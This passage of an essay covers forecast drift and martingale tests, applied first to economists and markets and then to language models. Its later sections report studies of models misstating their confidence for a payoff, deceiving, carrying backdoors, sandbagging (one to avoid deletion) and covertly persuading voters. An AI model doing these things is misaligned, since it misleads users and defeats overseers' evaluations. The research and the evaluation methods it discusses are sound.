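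Political loyalty also predicts the direction of a forecaster's bias. Marginal Revolution's *Partisan Bias in Professional Macroeconomic Forecasts* (2025) describes a study by Benjamin Kay, Aeimit Lakdawala and Jane Ryngaert, who matched economists in a *Wall Street Journal* survey to their party affiliations. When a Republican was president, Republican economists forecast growth 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points higher than Democratic economists did, and their forecasts were less accurate. The study found no such gap for inflation or unemployment.

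A steady bias like this doesn't affect the revisions as long as the same party holds the White House. The researchers could find it because they knew each forecaster's party and could compare forecasts under presidents of both parties. They still can't tell whether the Republicans believed their own numbers, although the loss of accuracy suggests that the bias did little to help them professionally.

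### Individuals revise too much and averages too little

*Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process* (Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko, 2015) tested whether revisions to the average forecast in surveys of economists predict the remaining error. When the average rose, the outcome tended to be higher still, so the average had not moved far enough.

Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2018), in *Over-reaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, ran the same test on individual forecasters. They examined 20 series of forecasts of growth, interest rates, housing and other variables, taken from two surveys with about 40 participants each. The average forecasts again moved too little in most series, but individuals tended to overreact. When an individual raised a forecast, the outcome tended to fall short of it.

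Both results can be true of the same people. Suppose growth will differ from everyone's current forecast by an unknown amount, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1 point. Each economist privately estimates this amount, with an independent error that has a standard deviation of 2 points. Because the estimates are noisy, each economist should move the forecast by only one fifth of their estimate, since 1²/(1² + 2²) = 0.2. If they wrongly think their errors have a standard deviation of only 1 point, they will move it by one half of their estimate instead.

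An economist whose private estimate is +2 points will raise the forecast by 1 point when 0.4 would be right, and should expect the forecast to fall back by 0.6 points. But if growth really will be 1 point higher, the private errors cancel out across a large group, and the average forecast rises by 0.5 points, leaving another 0.5 to go. Even if every economist gave their private estimate the correct weight, the average would rise by only 0.2 points, so an average that moves too little is not evidence that the individuals are dishonest or incompetent.

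Adam, Kuang and Xie (2025) tested this explanation in *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts* using the Philadelphia Fed's survey, whose form prints the latest official figure for each variable next to the space for the new forecast. The economists had forecast that figure a quarter earlier, so Adam and colleagues could calculate how much it surprised each of them. They then divided every revision into a part due to public news, a part due to the economist's earlier view and a remainder, which they treat as private information.

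The economists stayed too close to their earlier views on every variable. They overreacted to private information on nearly all variables and usually underreacted to public news. Adam and colleagues reproduced these patterns with a model in which economists underestimate the noise in their private information by a factor of 2 to 5. When they replaced each economist's private information with the group's average, the errors shrank, as they should if much of that information was noise.

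Overweighting private information could still be strategic, since a forecaster may want to stand out from the crowd. Adam and colleagues leave open why the economists do it. Broer and Kohlhas, in *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior*, argue that leading strategic models can explain why individuals revise too much, but not how they use public information. The models imply that forecasters combine it correctly with what they know privately, but economists overreact to some public signals, such as the previous survey's average forecast, and underreact to others. Broer and Kohlhas can explain this if each economist thinks their own information is better than it is, and better than everyone else's. I find overconfidence more convincing, especially as the survey is anonymous and offers little public reward for standing out.

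### Volunteers, a baseball website and betting markets

The best evidence on probabilities comes from Augenblick and Rabin, who calculated their ratio of movement to the fall in uncertainty for three large collections of reports. The ratio should be about 1.

| Source | Reports | Events | Movement divided by fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers forecasting world events | 593,218 | 291 | 1.20 |
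| Baseball website Fangraphs | 926,083 | 11,753 | 0.93 |
| Sports bets on the exchange Betfair | 7,422,530 | 286,257 | 1.05 |

The 3,408 volunteers moved their probabilities 20% too much. The organisers paid them to take part but not to be accurate, and the volunteers had no obvious reason to mislead anyone. Random error in the reports could explain the excess only if the errors had a standard deviation of 13 percentage points at a probability of 50%, which Augenblick and Rabin thought implausible.

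People also differed consistently in how much excess movement they showed. Among volunteers who made more reports than average, excess movement in the first half of a year correlated at 0.71 with excess movement in the second half. A reporter's record on old questions could therefore be a baseline for judging its revisions on new ones.

During a game, Fangraphs calculates each team's chance of winning from how often teams won in similar past situations. Its probabilities moved about 7% too little, and with so many games, chance can't explain the gap. Such a program can drift because it doesn't use earlier information, like the reporter who had forgotten the result of a coin toss by Tuesday. Suppose teams that lead 2–0 always win, but teams that lead 2–1 win only 75% of the time overall. If a team leading 2–0 concedes a run, a program that uses only the current score will lower the team's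 chance from 100% to 75%, even though the earlier score showed that the team would win.

The betting market's ratio was closest to 1, and it fell to 1.01 after Augenblick and Rabin removed very small trades. Anyone who could predict the direction of a price could profit by betting on it, and those bets would tend to remove the drift, whereas the volunteers' forecasts had no such correction.

### Did election forecasts move too much?

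The 2016 American presidential election started a dispute over the same question. In *Election Predictions as Martingales* (2018), Nassim Taleb criticised forecasters who cut Donald Trump's chances from 48% to 15% while stressing how uncertain the race was. He compared an election forecast to the price of an option that pays a fixed sum if a candidate wins. The more the race could still change, the closer the forecast should stay to 50% and the less it should move.

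For example, suppose a candidate leads by 4 points, and the change in the lead before election day is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4 points. The candidate's chance of winning is 84%. If the standard deviation is 16 points, the chance is only 60%. If the lead then disappears, the first forecast falls by 34 percentage points and the second by 10. A forecaster who underestimates how much opinion can change will therefore produce large swings that tend to reverse.

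Aubrey Clayton replied in 2019 that, under mild assumptions, a bettor can't make a sure profit from such forecasts. Taleb and Dhruv Madeka defended the comparison with options. The two sides were partly answering different questions. Clayton's argument answers the charge that the forecaster is incoherent, but a coherent model can still underestimate how much opinion will change.

We can't tell from one election whether that happened. A martingale at 48% has up to a 61% chance of falling to 15% at some point, so the fall that Taleb criticised proves nothing by itself. The chance of then climbing back to 48% is at most 15/48, or 31%, so the full round trip has up to a 19% chance. The forecast from the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight made roughly this round trip between late July and late September 2016. That is mildly suspicious, but less so because critics chose the example after seeing the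 swings.

In *Information, Incentives, and Goals in Election Forecasts* (2020), Andrew Gelman and colleagues stress that calibration is hard to check because there are so few presidential elections. They also discuss how incentives can affect how much uncertainty forecasters state. For example, a forecaster might exaggerate their uncertainty to avoid blame for a miss, and there would be too few elections to expose the exaggeration.

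### Weather forecasts that follow the market

Weather forecasts provide far more outcomes. On the exchange Kalshi, people bet on the next day's highest temperature in several American cities. Crosier (2026), in *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature*, used the prices to calculate the temperature the market expected. He compared it with the National Blend of Models, an automated US National Weather Service forecast that combines several weather models and updates every hour. The data cover 7,590 city-days across seven cities.

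After the first hour of trading, the market's typical error was 2.44°F, about 10% less than the Blend's 2.70°F. Crosier then compared how far each forecast moved toward the other and found that the Blend moved about four times as far. When the two differed by a typical amount, 1.49°F, the Blend's next update moved 0.063°F toward the market on average. A typical update to the Blend, 0.43°F, moved the market by 0.016°F.

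This drift is very hard to see in a single update, because the Blend's disagreement with the market explains only about 2% of the variation in its revisions ((0.063/0.43)² ≈ 0.02). Crosier could detect the drift because he had more than 112,000 hourly observations. It also accumulates, and by its last update the Blend had closed about 15% of its gap with the market.

The drift was not only the result of information that the Blend lacked. Traders could see every public forecast, while the Blend did not use the market's prices. But Crosier also combined six public forecasts, including the Blend, as well as he could, using only past data to choose the weights. The market's advantage over this combination was just 3% after the first hour. Much of the information in the market's prices was therefore already in other public forecasts, and the Blend had not made full use of it.

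If a person's forecasts drifted toward the market in this way, an evaluator might suspect that the person knew the better answer and was revealing it gradually. The Blend is a computer program that averages weather models, so it has no motive to delay.

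## Do language models' probabilities drift without a motive to mislead?

Language models' probabilities drift even when nobody has given the models a reason to mislead. He and colleagues measured the Martingale Score in 36 set-ups where a model reasoned step by step, with no reward for any particular answer and no instruction to favour one. The score was positive in all 36 and statistically significant in 33. If the models had been coherent and had the right expectations, a test at the 5% level should have flagged about two of the 36. An evaluator who treated a significant score as proof of misreporting would have accused nearly every model on nearly every kind of question.

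### Reasoning that strengthens first impressions

He et al. tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek V3, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout, all released by the spring of 2025. Some questions asked for forecasts of events listed on the forecasting site Metaculus and the betting market Polymarket. Others came from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite counterarguments. The rest asked whether a conference should accept a research paper, given its abstract and reviews.

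In half of the set-ups, the model wrote out its reasoning in steps (a *chain of thought*). In the other half, two copies of the model debated the question from opposite sides. A judge model, usually GPT-4o, assigned a probability after each step. Each model ran once with no special instruction, once told to doubt its own opinion, and once told to argue only for that opinion. This gives 18 set-ups per row of the table.

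| Questions | Method | Positive scores | Positive and significant | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | Chain of thought | 18 | 15 | +0.04 |
| Forecasts | Debate | 6 | 0 | −0.01 |
| ChangeMyView | Chain of thought | 18 | 18 | +0.10 |
| ChangeMyView | Debate | 17 | 4 | +0.07 |
| Paper reviews | Chain of thought | 15 | 15 | +0.06 |
| Paper reviews | Debate | 18 | 11 | +0.14 |

These scores apply to a single step of reasoning. With a score of 0.04, two forecasts that start 60 points apart, at 20% and 80%, would be about 62 points apart after one step and about 73 after five. On ChangeMyView, they would be 66 points apart after one step.

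Chain of thought gave positive scores in 51 of 54 set-ups. The other three scores were negative, and all came from paper reviews in which the model was told to argue only for its own opinion, which should have produced the most entrenchment. He et al. report average scores of 0.037 for forecasts, 0.103 for ChangeMyView and 0.086 for paper reviews. The paper-review average matches their individual scores only if the three negative scores are counted as positive. With the signs kept, it is 0.057.

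On forecasts, the average score was, as expected, lowest for models told to doubt themselves (0.018), higher for models with no instruction (0.031) and highest for models told to argue for one side (0.062). So even an explicit instruction to be one-sided only doubled the ordinary drift. The models also differed a lot. Gemini scored 0.076 with no instruction and 0.034 when told to be one-sided, so a threshold based on one model could easily be wrong for another.

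Debate removed the drift from forecasts, or at least made it too small to detect. Part of the reason is the method itself, in which the two sides take turns and each speech tends to undo the last. He et al. conclude that debate reduces entrenchment overall, but on paper reviews it more than doubled the average score. The debate scores were also less precise. For example, GPT-4o's score of +0.094 on ChangeMyView was not significant with debate, while DeepSeek R1's smaller score of +0.050 was significant with chain of thought.

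He and colleagues also tested the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in the spring of 2025 because it flattered users. It scored +0.070 on ChangeMyView, almost the same as the version in the main experiment, which scored +0.067, although the prompts differed somewhat. The model had nobody to flatter in these tests, because nobody had told it what they wanted to hear. A general drift score may therefore be of little use for detecting a bias that depends on the listener.

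Set-ups with drift scores further from zero also tended to have worse Brier scores. For forecasts made with chain of thought, the fitted Brier score was slightly below 0.25 for a set-up without drift and slightly above 0.25 for one with a drift score of 0.04. A forecaster who always says 50% scores exactly 0.25, so neither result is good. He and colleagues still found the link after controlling for the model, the instruction and the method, but they did not find it for paper reviews. The analysis also compares whole set-ups, so it can't show that drift caused the errors.

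### What the judge could see

It is somewhat unclear whether this drift was the first model's or the judge's. Under the prompt, the judge gives its own assessment "as an independent third-party observer", including an initial probability before the first step. If a one-sided argument persuades the judge, the score rises regardless of what the first model believed.

He and colleagues compared GPT-4o's readings with those of three other models and two people. The correlations ranged from 0.72 to 0.88, though the two people rated only about 20 problems each. This agreement makes it unlikely that GPT-4o had an unusual bias, but all the judges could have shared a bias.

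One such bias could come from the layout of the task. The judge sees the whole chain at once but is told to base its probability for each step only on the steps up to that point. It may not be able to ignore how the argument ends.

Suppose that without this hindsight the judge's readings would be a martingale. Let S be the variance of the first reading across questions and V the variance of the later change. If a fraction w of the later change leaks into the first reading, that reading is slightly too high on questions that are about to rise and slightly too low on those about to fall. The Martingale Score becomes

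M = w(1 − w)V / (S + w²V)

With standard deviations of 0.20 for the first reading and 0.10 for the change, a leak of one fifth gives a score of 0.0016/0.0404, or about +0.04, which is as large as the average score on forecasts. This doesn't show that hindsight produced the published scores, but an evaluator can easily remove the risk by showing the judge one step at a time.

### New data and the opposite sign

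Akke and colleagues gave their models new data, which He and colleagues' models did not receive. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7. In each of ten rounds, a model proposed a batch of experiments and then received the results, which came from existing datasets. A judge read only the model's reasoning for that round, so it could not see how later rounds would turn out.

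The models still overreacted after the correction for noise, with a negative Martingale Score and positive excess movement in all three versions of the task. One version replaced the chemical names with labels such as car makes and trees, so knowledge of chemistry was not the cause. Beliefs moved about three times as far after the first batch of results as after later ones. Akke and colleagues found the same pattern when they inferred beliefs from the experiments the models chose, which suggests that excited wording in the reasoning had not misled the judge. However, the judge's readings were overconfident compared with the true results, and Akke and colleagues couldn't tell how much of that overconfidence came from the judge.

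Akke et al. think that models become entrenched when they reason without data and overreact when they receive it. He et al. note that they studied only internal reasoning and left new evidence for future work. But other experiments suggest that new evidence doesn't always have the same effect.

*Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) found that the model Qwen3-32B overreacted in a purely numerical task. The model saw 40 past values of a series and then made forecasts over 40 more rounds. When past values were no help in predicting the next one, raising a forecast by 10 units predicted an outcome about 4.6 units below the forecast. In a random walk, where each value is the previous one plus a random change, the shortfall was 2.6 units. People had shown the same pattern in an earlier experiment.

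*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) found the opposite with news reports. Models were given information published after their training data ended, and their revisions were compared with those of human forecasters. The models often revised their forecasts in the right direction, but much too little. Perhaps the results differ because a table of results makes one option look like the winner, while a news article leaves the model to work out how much the news matters.

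Noise in the readings explains less of the disagreement. Independent errors can't produce the positive scores He and colleagues found, and the negative scores in the biochemical study stayed negative after the correction. The judge's hindsight is a bigger problem because it raises the score and only He and colleagues' design allowed it.

The newer models may also reason differently. DeepSeek R1, which its developers had trained to reason at length, entrenched significantly less than the other models in He and colleagues' comparison, and the newer models reason in a similar way to R1. But less entrenchment would only bring the score toward zero, so it would not by itself explain a negative score. To separate the age of the model from the type of evidence, researchers would need to give the 2026 models He and colleagues' questions and give the older models the biochemical data.

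Of the three explanations, the type of evidence seems the best supported, because it also fits the contrast between numbers and news. An evaluator should therefore collect a baseline from the same model on the same kind of task. If a model normally overreacts to test results, strategic smoothing could cancel the overreaction and leave a score of zero.

### Drift without a judge

Researchers can read the probabilities directly from the model's output instead of using judges. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so on a multiple-choice question its probabilities for A, B, C and D are exact numbers.

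Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) ran an earlier martingale test on artificial tasks, such as continuing a series of random yes-or-no results or numbers drawn from a bell curve. They found violations and concluded that language models are not Bayesian in general. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) extend that work to ordinary questions in *From Drift to Coherence*.

Kim and colleagues asked a model to answer the same question many times in a row, one letter per line, and recorded its probabilities before each new answer. The model's own answers give it no outside information, but its probabilities may still change in response to them, provided the changes balance out on average. For example, suppose it gives A a 60% chance. If writing A raises that to 70%, writing any other answer must lower it to 45% on average, because 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 45% = 60%. Averaged over many runs, the probability of A should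 therefore stay at 60% after every answer.

The averages for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, drifted clearly over about the first five answers and then settled. Kim and colleagues reduced the drift in two ways. In the first, they asked the question separately a few times in the usual way and put those answers at the start of the list as *seed answers*. In the second, they trained the model further to make its early probabilities match the ones it would reach several answers later. In tests on Llama and a second small model, OLMo-3-7B, the training reduced drift more than the seed answers did, and using both worked best.

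The probabilities sometimes settled at poor values. On a test of common sense, Llama got 78% right when asked normally but only 50% with the long lists of answers without seeds, so it had settled on worse answers. Five seeds brought accuracy back to 78% but increased the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 0.107 to 0.197. On a general knowledge test, the same seeds reduced that gap from 0.246 to 0.128.

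There was no judge, so errors in reading beliefs can't explain this drift. The training needs no correct answers, and Kim and colleagues warn that it stabilises a model's beliefs whether or not they are true. A developer could therefore use it to remove the drift from a model's reports without making them more honest, which would make drift harder to use as evidence.

### Forecasts revised during research

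A forecasting agent is a language model that searches for information before it gives a probability. Some agents record a new probability after every search, producing a series that an evaluator could test for drift.

Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, built an agent that takes up to ten steps and keeps a running summary of the evidence with its current probability. In one run he reports, the agent estimated the probability that the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. It started at 50% and fell to 5% after reading that attempts to rename places usually fail. It rose to 65% after reading about the American president's order and a change on Google Maps. It stayed there through several inconclusive searches, then submitted 28%. WorldAtlas did not make the change in time.

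The final fall of 37 points came from evidence that the agent had already found but took into account only when it wrote its final answer. This evidence suggested that the site used fixed map images, which somebody would have to edit by hand. An evaluator who assumed that every honest revision needs new evidence would have flagged this one, even though it was the agent's best piece of reasoning.

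The whole run is less suspicious than it looks. If we count the outcome as the last report, the squared revisions add up to 0.78, about three times the 0.25 expected from a coherent forecaster starting at 50%, but such a forecaster could still move that much up to 32% of the time. Four other runs on the same question took different paths, and the five final forecasts averaged 57%. If an evaluator took Monday's report from one run and Tuesday's from another, the difference between the runs would look like a revision.

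The running summary reduced this problem for some models. On questions from prediction markets, the typical spread between repeated runs of Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 9.4 percentage points without the summary to 3.0 with it. The spread for GPT-5.4 rose slightly.

Murphy also tried replacing the agent's own judgement with Bayes' theorem. A model rated how typical each search result would be if the event were going to happen and if it were not, and a formula combined the ratings, so the forecast depended on their accuracy. On 80 questions, the best version had a Brier score of about 0.117, worse than the 0.088 for the agent's own updates. The formula did best when it counted each piece of evidence at about a third of its estimated strength, as one might expect when search results repeat one another.

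Several studies have found that forecasts improve as agents do more research. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Brier scores generally improve between an agent's first and last recorded beliefs. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) followed agents that returned to the same question on later dates, and used other models' notes to estimate how much new evidence had appeared in each interval. The agents' Brier scores improved by an average of 0.007 in the quarter of intervals with the least new evidence and 0.071 in the quarter with the most.

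A forecast can become more accurate over time and still drift predictably. If a model takes in news slowly, its forecasts improve every week, but anyone who has seen the news can predict which way they will move. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' forecasts with prices on the betting exchange Kalshi over 1,367 events. Some of the leading models were more accurate than the market well before the outcome, but the market overtook them in the final hours because it took in breaking news faster. This happened even though the models received the latest market prices.

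Based on the notes in *Forecast-Dojo*, an evaluator could measure drift separately in busy and quiet news weeks. Slow reactions to news should mostly produce drift after a busy week, whereas a planned climb toward a target would continue through quiet ones.

Poor updating is hard to detect from outcomes. Chai and colleagues examined 150 runs on 30 market questions and found that agents in some of them overstated evidence or changed their probabilities without enough support. Agents picked the right outcome about as often in these runs as in runs without such errors. Chai and colleagues then trained a model by rewarding revisions that another model, which did not know the outcome, judged to reflect the evidence. The trained model's Brier score on 126 market questions was 0.147, compared with 0.162 before this stage of training and 0.134 for the market itself.

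### When the answer comes before the argument

All these methods treat a model's written reasoning as a record of how its credence changes. That assumption would be wrong if the model had settled on its answer before it wrote the reasoning. The text might move gradually from 40% to 70% even though the model's credence was 70% from the first line.

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) looked for the moment when a model settles on its answer. The researchers cut the model's reasoning short after each step and asked for the answer. In many chains of reasoning, the final answer appears at some step and later steps don't change it. They then trained a *probe*, a small program that reads the model's internal activity, to recognise that moment. Stopping where the probe indicated worked better than cutting every chain at the same fraction of its length. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) describes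 related work by Cox and colleagues, who could read the final answer from a model's internal activity long before it was clear from the text.

Models can decide even earlier. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied models choosing whether to use a tool, such as a search engine. A simple probe could predict the choice with high confidence before the model answered, and in some cases before it wrote any reasoning. Altering the internal activity associated with the decision reversed the model's behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the task. The model then often justified the new choice in its written reasoning.

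But a model can't settle every question in advance. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) cut short the reasoning of two small Qwen 2.5 models on school arithmetic problems. The models already had the answer after the first step on fewer than 5% of the problems they eventually got right, and their accuracy rose as the reasoning continued. A model seems more likely to decide early whether to use a tool than to have the result of a calculation it hasn't done. Forecasting involves both quick impressions and long chains of inference, so we can't assume results from either kind of task apply to it.

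Unlike an observer with private evidence, a probe uses only information already inside the model. If it can predict the final stated probability, then the drift in the written reasoning is predictable without outside knowledge. But that information may not be available to the part of the process that writes the report, and what the probe detects may not be a credence.

An evaluator can cut the model's reasoning short after each step and ask for its probability. This keeps the judge's opinions and hindsight out of the estimates. The answers are still only reports, but they come from the model under test.

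### Entrenchment or motivated reasoning?

A model can decide early without preferring a particular answer. In the experiment by Esakkiraja and colleagues, the models argued for choices that the researchers had imposed on them, so a one-sided argument can arise without a motive. *Motivated reasoning* refers only to cases where a preference for one answer affects how the reasoner treats the evidence.

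Suppose a model would prefer to conclude that a system will pass its test. Its initial estimate is 30% for some systems and 70% for others. Ordinary entrenchment would lower the 30% estimates and raise the 70% estimates, while motivated reasoning would raise both. An evaluator who looked only at the systems that started at 70% could not tell entrenchment from motivated reasoning.

The Martingale Score is poorly suited to finding motivated reasoning. If reasoning raises every probability by five points, the score, which is the regression's slope, is zero, and the shift appears only in the constant. If reasoning moves each probability a tenth of the way to 100%, the score is −0.1, which looks like overreaction. A preference for the same side of every question therefore can't by itself explain the positive scores He and colleagues found.

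Preferences that varied from question to question could still have contributed to those scores. On ChangeMyView, a model's first response may reflect opinions it acquired in training. Further motivated reasoning would then push it toward the side it already favoured, just as entrenchment does. This may be one reason the scores were higher there than on forecasts, although opinions also leave more room for one-sided argument than events do.

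To separate the two explanations, the evaluator needs questions on which the evidence initially leads the model away from the answer it is suspected of preferring. The evaluator should also ask each question with yes and no swapped, in case the model tends to agree. If the probabilities move toward the suspected answer from both sides, a preference becomes a plausible explanation. The case is much stronger if the evaluator changes which answer benefits the model, keeps the evidence the same, and the movement reverses. Even then, the model may believe its own conclusion, so showing strategic misreporting would also require evidence that the stated probability differs from the model's actual credence.

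## Do language models shade their probabilities when they gain by it?

Language models shade their stated probabilities when an experimenter tells them what they stand to gain. Several studies from 2026 show this by comparing the same model's answers under different incentives, or with and without an incentive. Almost all of their evidence comes from single reports, so they don't show how a model's reports would change over several weeks.

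### An agent that wants to be hired

Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, study an AI agent that earns a fee whenever a user gives it a task, even if it fails. Before each task, the agent learns whether its chance of success is low or high, then tells the user either "low" or "high". The user can hire the agent or do the work themselves, which takes more effort but always succeeds. The user wants to hire the agent only for tasks it will probably complete.

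The user doesn't know whether the agent is honest or how capable it is. If the agent claims high confidence and fails, it may have been lying or unlucky. If the user doesn't hire it, they don't learn how it would have done.

Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting cannot be an equilibrium of the two-round version of this game. If the user expected every agent to be honest, they would attribute any failure after a confident report to bad luck. An agent with a hard task could then claim high confidence, collect the fee and lose no trust.

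How often the agent should lie depends on its reputation. If the user would hire it again even after a failure, it should always claim high confidence. But suppose one failure would end the relationship, and a hard task has a 15% chance of success. By lying, the agent earns one fee now but has an 85% chance of losing the next. It should lie every time if today's fee is worth more to it than 0.85 times the next one, and only some of the time otherwise. When it lies only some of the time, it lies more often to a user who trusts it more, because that user is more likely to attribute a failure to bad luck.

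The agent could also under-report, by claiming low confidence on an easy task. This can pay only if the user takes a low report to be at least as good a sign as a high one. Let h be the share of agents the user believes are honest, and let a and b be the shares of easy and hard tasks on which strategic agents claim high confidence. The user will then hear a high report on h + (1 − h)a of easy tasks and (1 − h)b of hard ones. A low report is at least as good a sign only if the second share is at least as large as the first, which means

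b − a ≥ h/(1 − h)

The left side can't be more than 1, so h can't be more than one half. If 40% of agents are honest, the strategic ones would have to claim high confidence on at least two thirds of their hard tasks, even if they never did so on easy ones. The user would in effect be treating high confidence as a sign that a task is hard.

Under-reporting is so unusual in this game because the agent is rewarded only for being hired. The game leaves out a much simpler reason a model might claim low ability, which is to avoid restrictions.

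Arghal and colleagues then had a language model play the agent. They told the model its true chance of success, so misjudgment could not explain a false report. Across 100 combinations of reputation and patience, the model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail and on 98% of the easy ones.

In situations where the best strategy was to lie every time, the model lied about 72% of the time. On average, it estimated a 68% chance that the user would hire it after a confident report, when the user was certain to. It chose the report that it estimated would earn more 95% of the time.

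In a second experiment, the model answered real multiple-choice questions in mathematics and estimated its own chance of being right. When the researchers simply asked for its confidence, it averaged 82.2%, but it got 72.6% of the answers right. The game doubled this overconfidence, from 9.6 to 19.2 percentage points. It also made the reports less informative. The model's average confidence was 28.5 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones without the game, but only 13.9 points higher with it. A user therefore could not correct the reports by subtracting a fixed amount.

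The first experiment gives good evidence that the model was responding to the incentive, although the game's instructions might have changed its answers even without the fee. The instructions stayed the same while the weight on today's fee varied, and the model lied 12 to 16 percentage points more often once that weight passed the level at which lying should always be the better strategy.

### A steady exaggeration

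In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Amiri-Margavi and colleagues (2026) built a test from the cheap-talk model, in which a speaker and a listener want different things. A language model saw a number between 0 and 1 and sent one message to a listener, who had to estimate the number. They told the model that it would do best if the estimate was too high by a stated amount, called the bias, which ranged from 0 to 0.12.

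At the largest bias, the theory allows the speaker to communicate at most two ranges, such as "low" and "high". The models instead tended to state the true number plus the bias. The table shows the straight line that best fits their reports at each level of bias.

| Bias | Slope | Constant added |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 0.01 | 0.999 | 0.007 |
| 0.04 | 0.994 | 0.035 |
| 0.08 | 0.968 | 0.077 |
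| 0.12 | 0.904 | 0.130 |

The results come from 12,000 messages by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 70B. They were almost the same whether the prompt told the models to maximise their payoff or stressed that honesty was important. Claude answered all 15 questions about the rules correctly, GPT-4o 13, Gemini 10 and Llama only 1, so Llama's messages may not reflect a strategy.

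A model might distort its credences in the same way, although the number in this test is not a probability. With the line for a bias of 0.08, it would state 46.4% when its credence was 40%. Like any straight-line distortion, this would cause no predictable drift until the question resolved.

Hasani Balyani and colleagues could measure the exaggeration because they knew the true numbers. An evaluator who doesn't know a model's credence could ask the model the same question when it has nothing to gain, then compare the two reports. In this example, the comparison would immediately show the six-point difference.

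### Answers that models defend but don't believe

Researchers can also look for the credence behind a report by asking a second question. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely each of their answers was to be true (belief) and how firmly they could defend it if challenged (commitment), both on a scale from 0.05 to 0.95.

Some prompts told the models to give false answers. On the resulting answers that counted as deceptive, average belief was between 0.05 and 0.12 for all three main models tested. Commitment was higher, mostly between 0.2 and 0.5, and instructions could raise it further. On one set of questions, Qwen3-32B had a commitment of 0.44 when told to make a false answer seem honest. When Asad and colleagues also told it to report the highest confidence it could justify, commitment rose to 0.85 while belief fell from 0.07 to 0.05.

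The models also gave misleading answers without being told to, in scenarios that put them under pressure or gave them conflicting goals. Another language model, which could read their reasoning, labeled answers as misleading or not. Qwen3-32B and GLM-4.7-Flash reported 22 to 49 points less belief in the misleading answers than in their others.

A model might have reported low belief only because it was playing a role, so Asad and colleagues showed each answer to the same model in a new conversation without the original instructions. Among answers originally given under neutral instructions, the models' stated belief averaged 0.16 to 0.56 for the misleading ones and 0.77 to 0.81 for the others.

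Some models trained with a backdoor, a trigger that makes a model behave differently, were exceptions. They had learned to answer yes-or-no questions falsely when the message contained, for example, a woman's name. Two models with this trigger reported beliefs of 0.84 and 0.87 in their false answers. Asad and colleagues think these models behave as though they believe the false answers, which would make the answers honest errors. But the models also report the belief scores themselves, and the training may have taught them to answer both questions consistently without changing their underlying credences.

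Also, no one gave the models a reason to hide their low belief. If a model understated its abilities in order to avoid restrictions, it would have the same reason to understate them when asked again.

### Sandbagging

In 2024, van der Weij and colleagues provided early evidence that language models can control how badly they do on a test. *Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) reports that models in the 2024 experiments could underperform on selected tests when instructed to, and *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that they could lower their performance to resemble a weaker system. To imitate a weaker system, a model must aim for a particular score, and the result is harder to notice than a complete failure.

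In a later audit, Taylor and colleagues had one team train a group of models, some of which hid an ability, and another team try to identify which ones. The auditors could not reliably tell the sandbagging models from the harmless ones, in large part because of false alarms. The first team had trained the sandbagging models to underperform, so the results do not show how often a model would sandbag without being trained to.

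*Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a summary by the law firm CMS, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found that models could sometimes sandbag when prompted but had seen no evidence of them doing so spontaneously. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a model that worked out all the correct answers but submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had told it to preserve itself. The threat of deletion gave that model an obvious incentive, so the two accounts need not conflict.

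Cacioli tried a check that psychologists use on people suspected of faking memory loss. On a test with ten options per question, someone who knows nothing will get about 10% right by guessing. A score well below 10% suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. Cacioli told three small models to underperform, and none scored below chance in any of four subjects; the lowest score was 15.6%. Two mostly didn't follow the instruction, and the third favoured certain answer letters regardless of which was correct. A score above chance therefore doesn't show that a model is answering as well as it can.

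Sandbagging also makes it less informative to compare a model's forecasts with outcomes. Suppose a model says it has a 20% chance of passing each of 100 tests that it could easily pass. If it deliberately fails 80 of them, its forecasts will be perfectly calibrated, and its average stated probability will still be 20% after the results arrive. Outcomes can expose a false forecast only if the model can't control them, so an evaluator who suspects sandbagging should also ask the model to forecast other systems' results.

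### Persuasion over eight weeks

A model that shades its numbers to persuade someone may need to keep doing it for weeks. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested slow, hidden persuasion on 3,160 American voters, who first spent four weeks getting used to a chatbot the researchers had built. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version that quietly argued against their view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation gave it a natural opening. The others used the ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

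The single open conversation shifted support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 21 percentage points. The hidden campaign shifted it by about 1 point, which was too small to distinguish from zero, but a broader measure based on three questions did show a small effect. Weekly surveys gave no clear sign that the effect grew over time.

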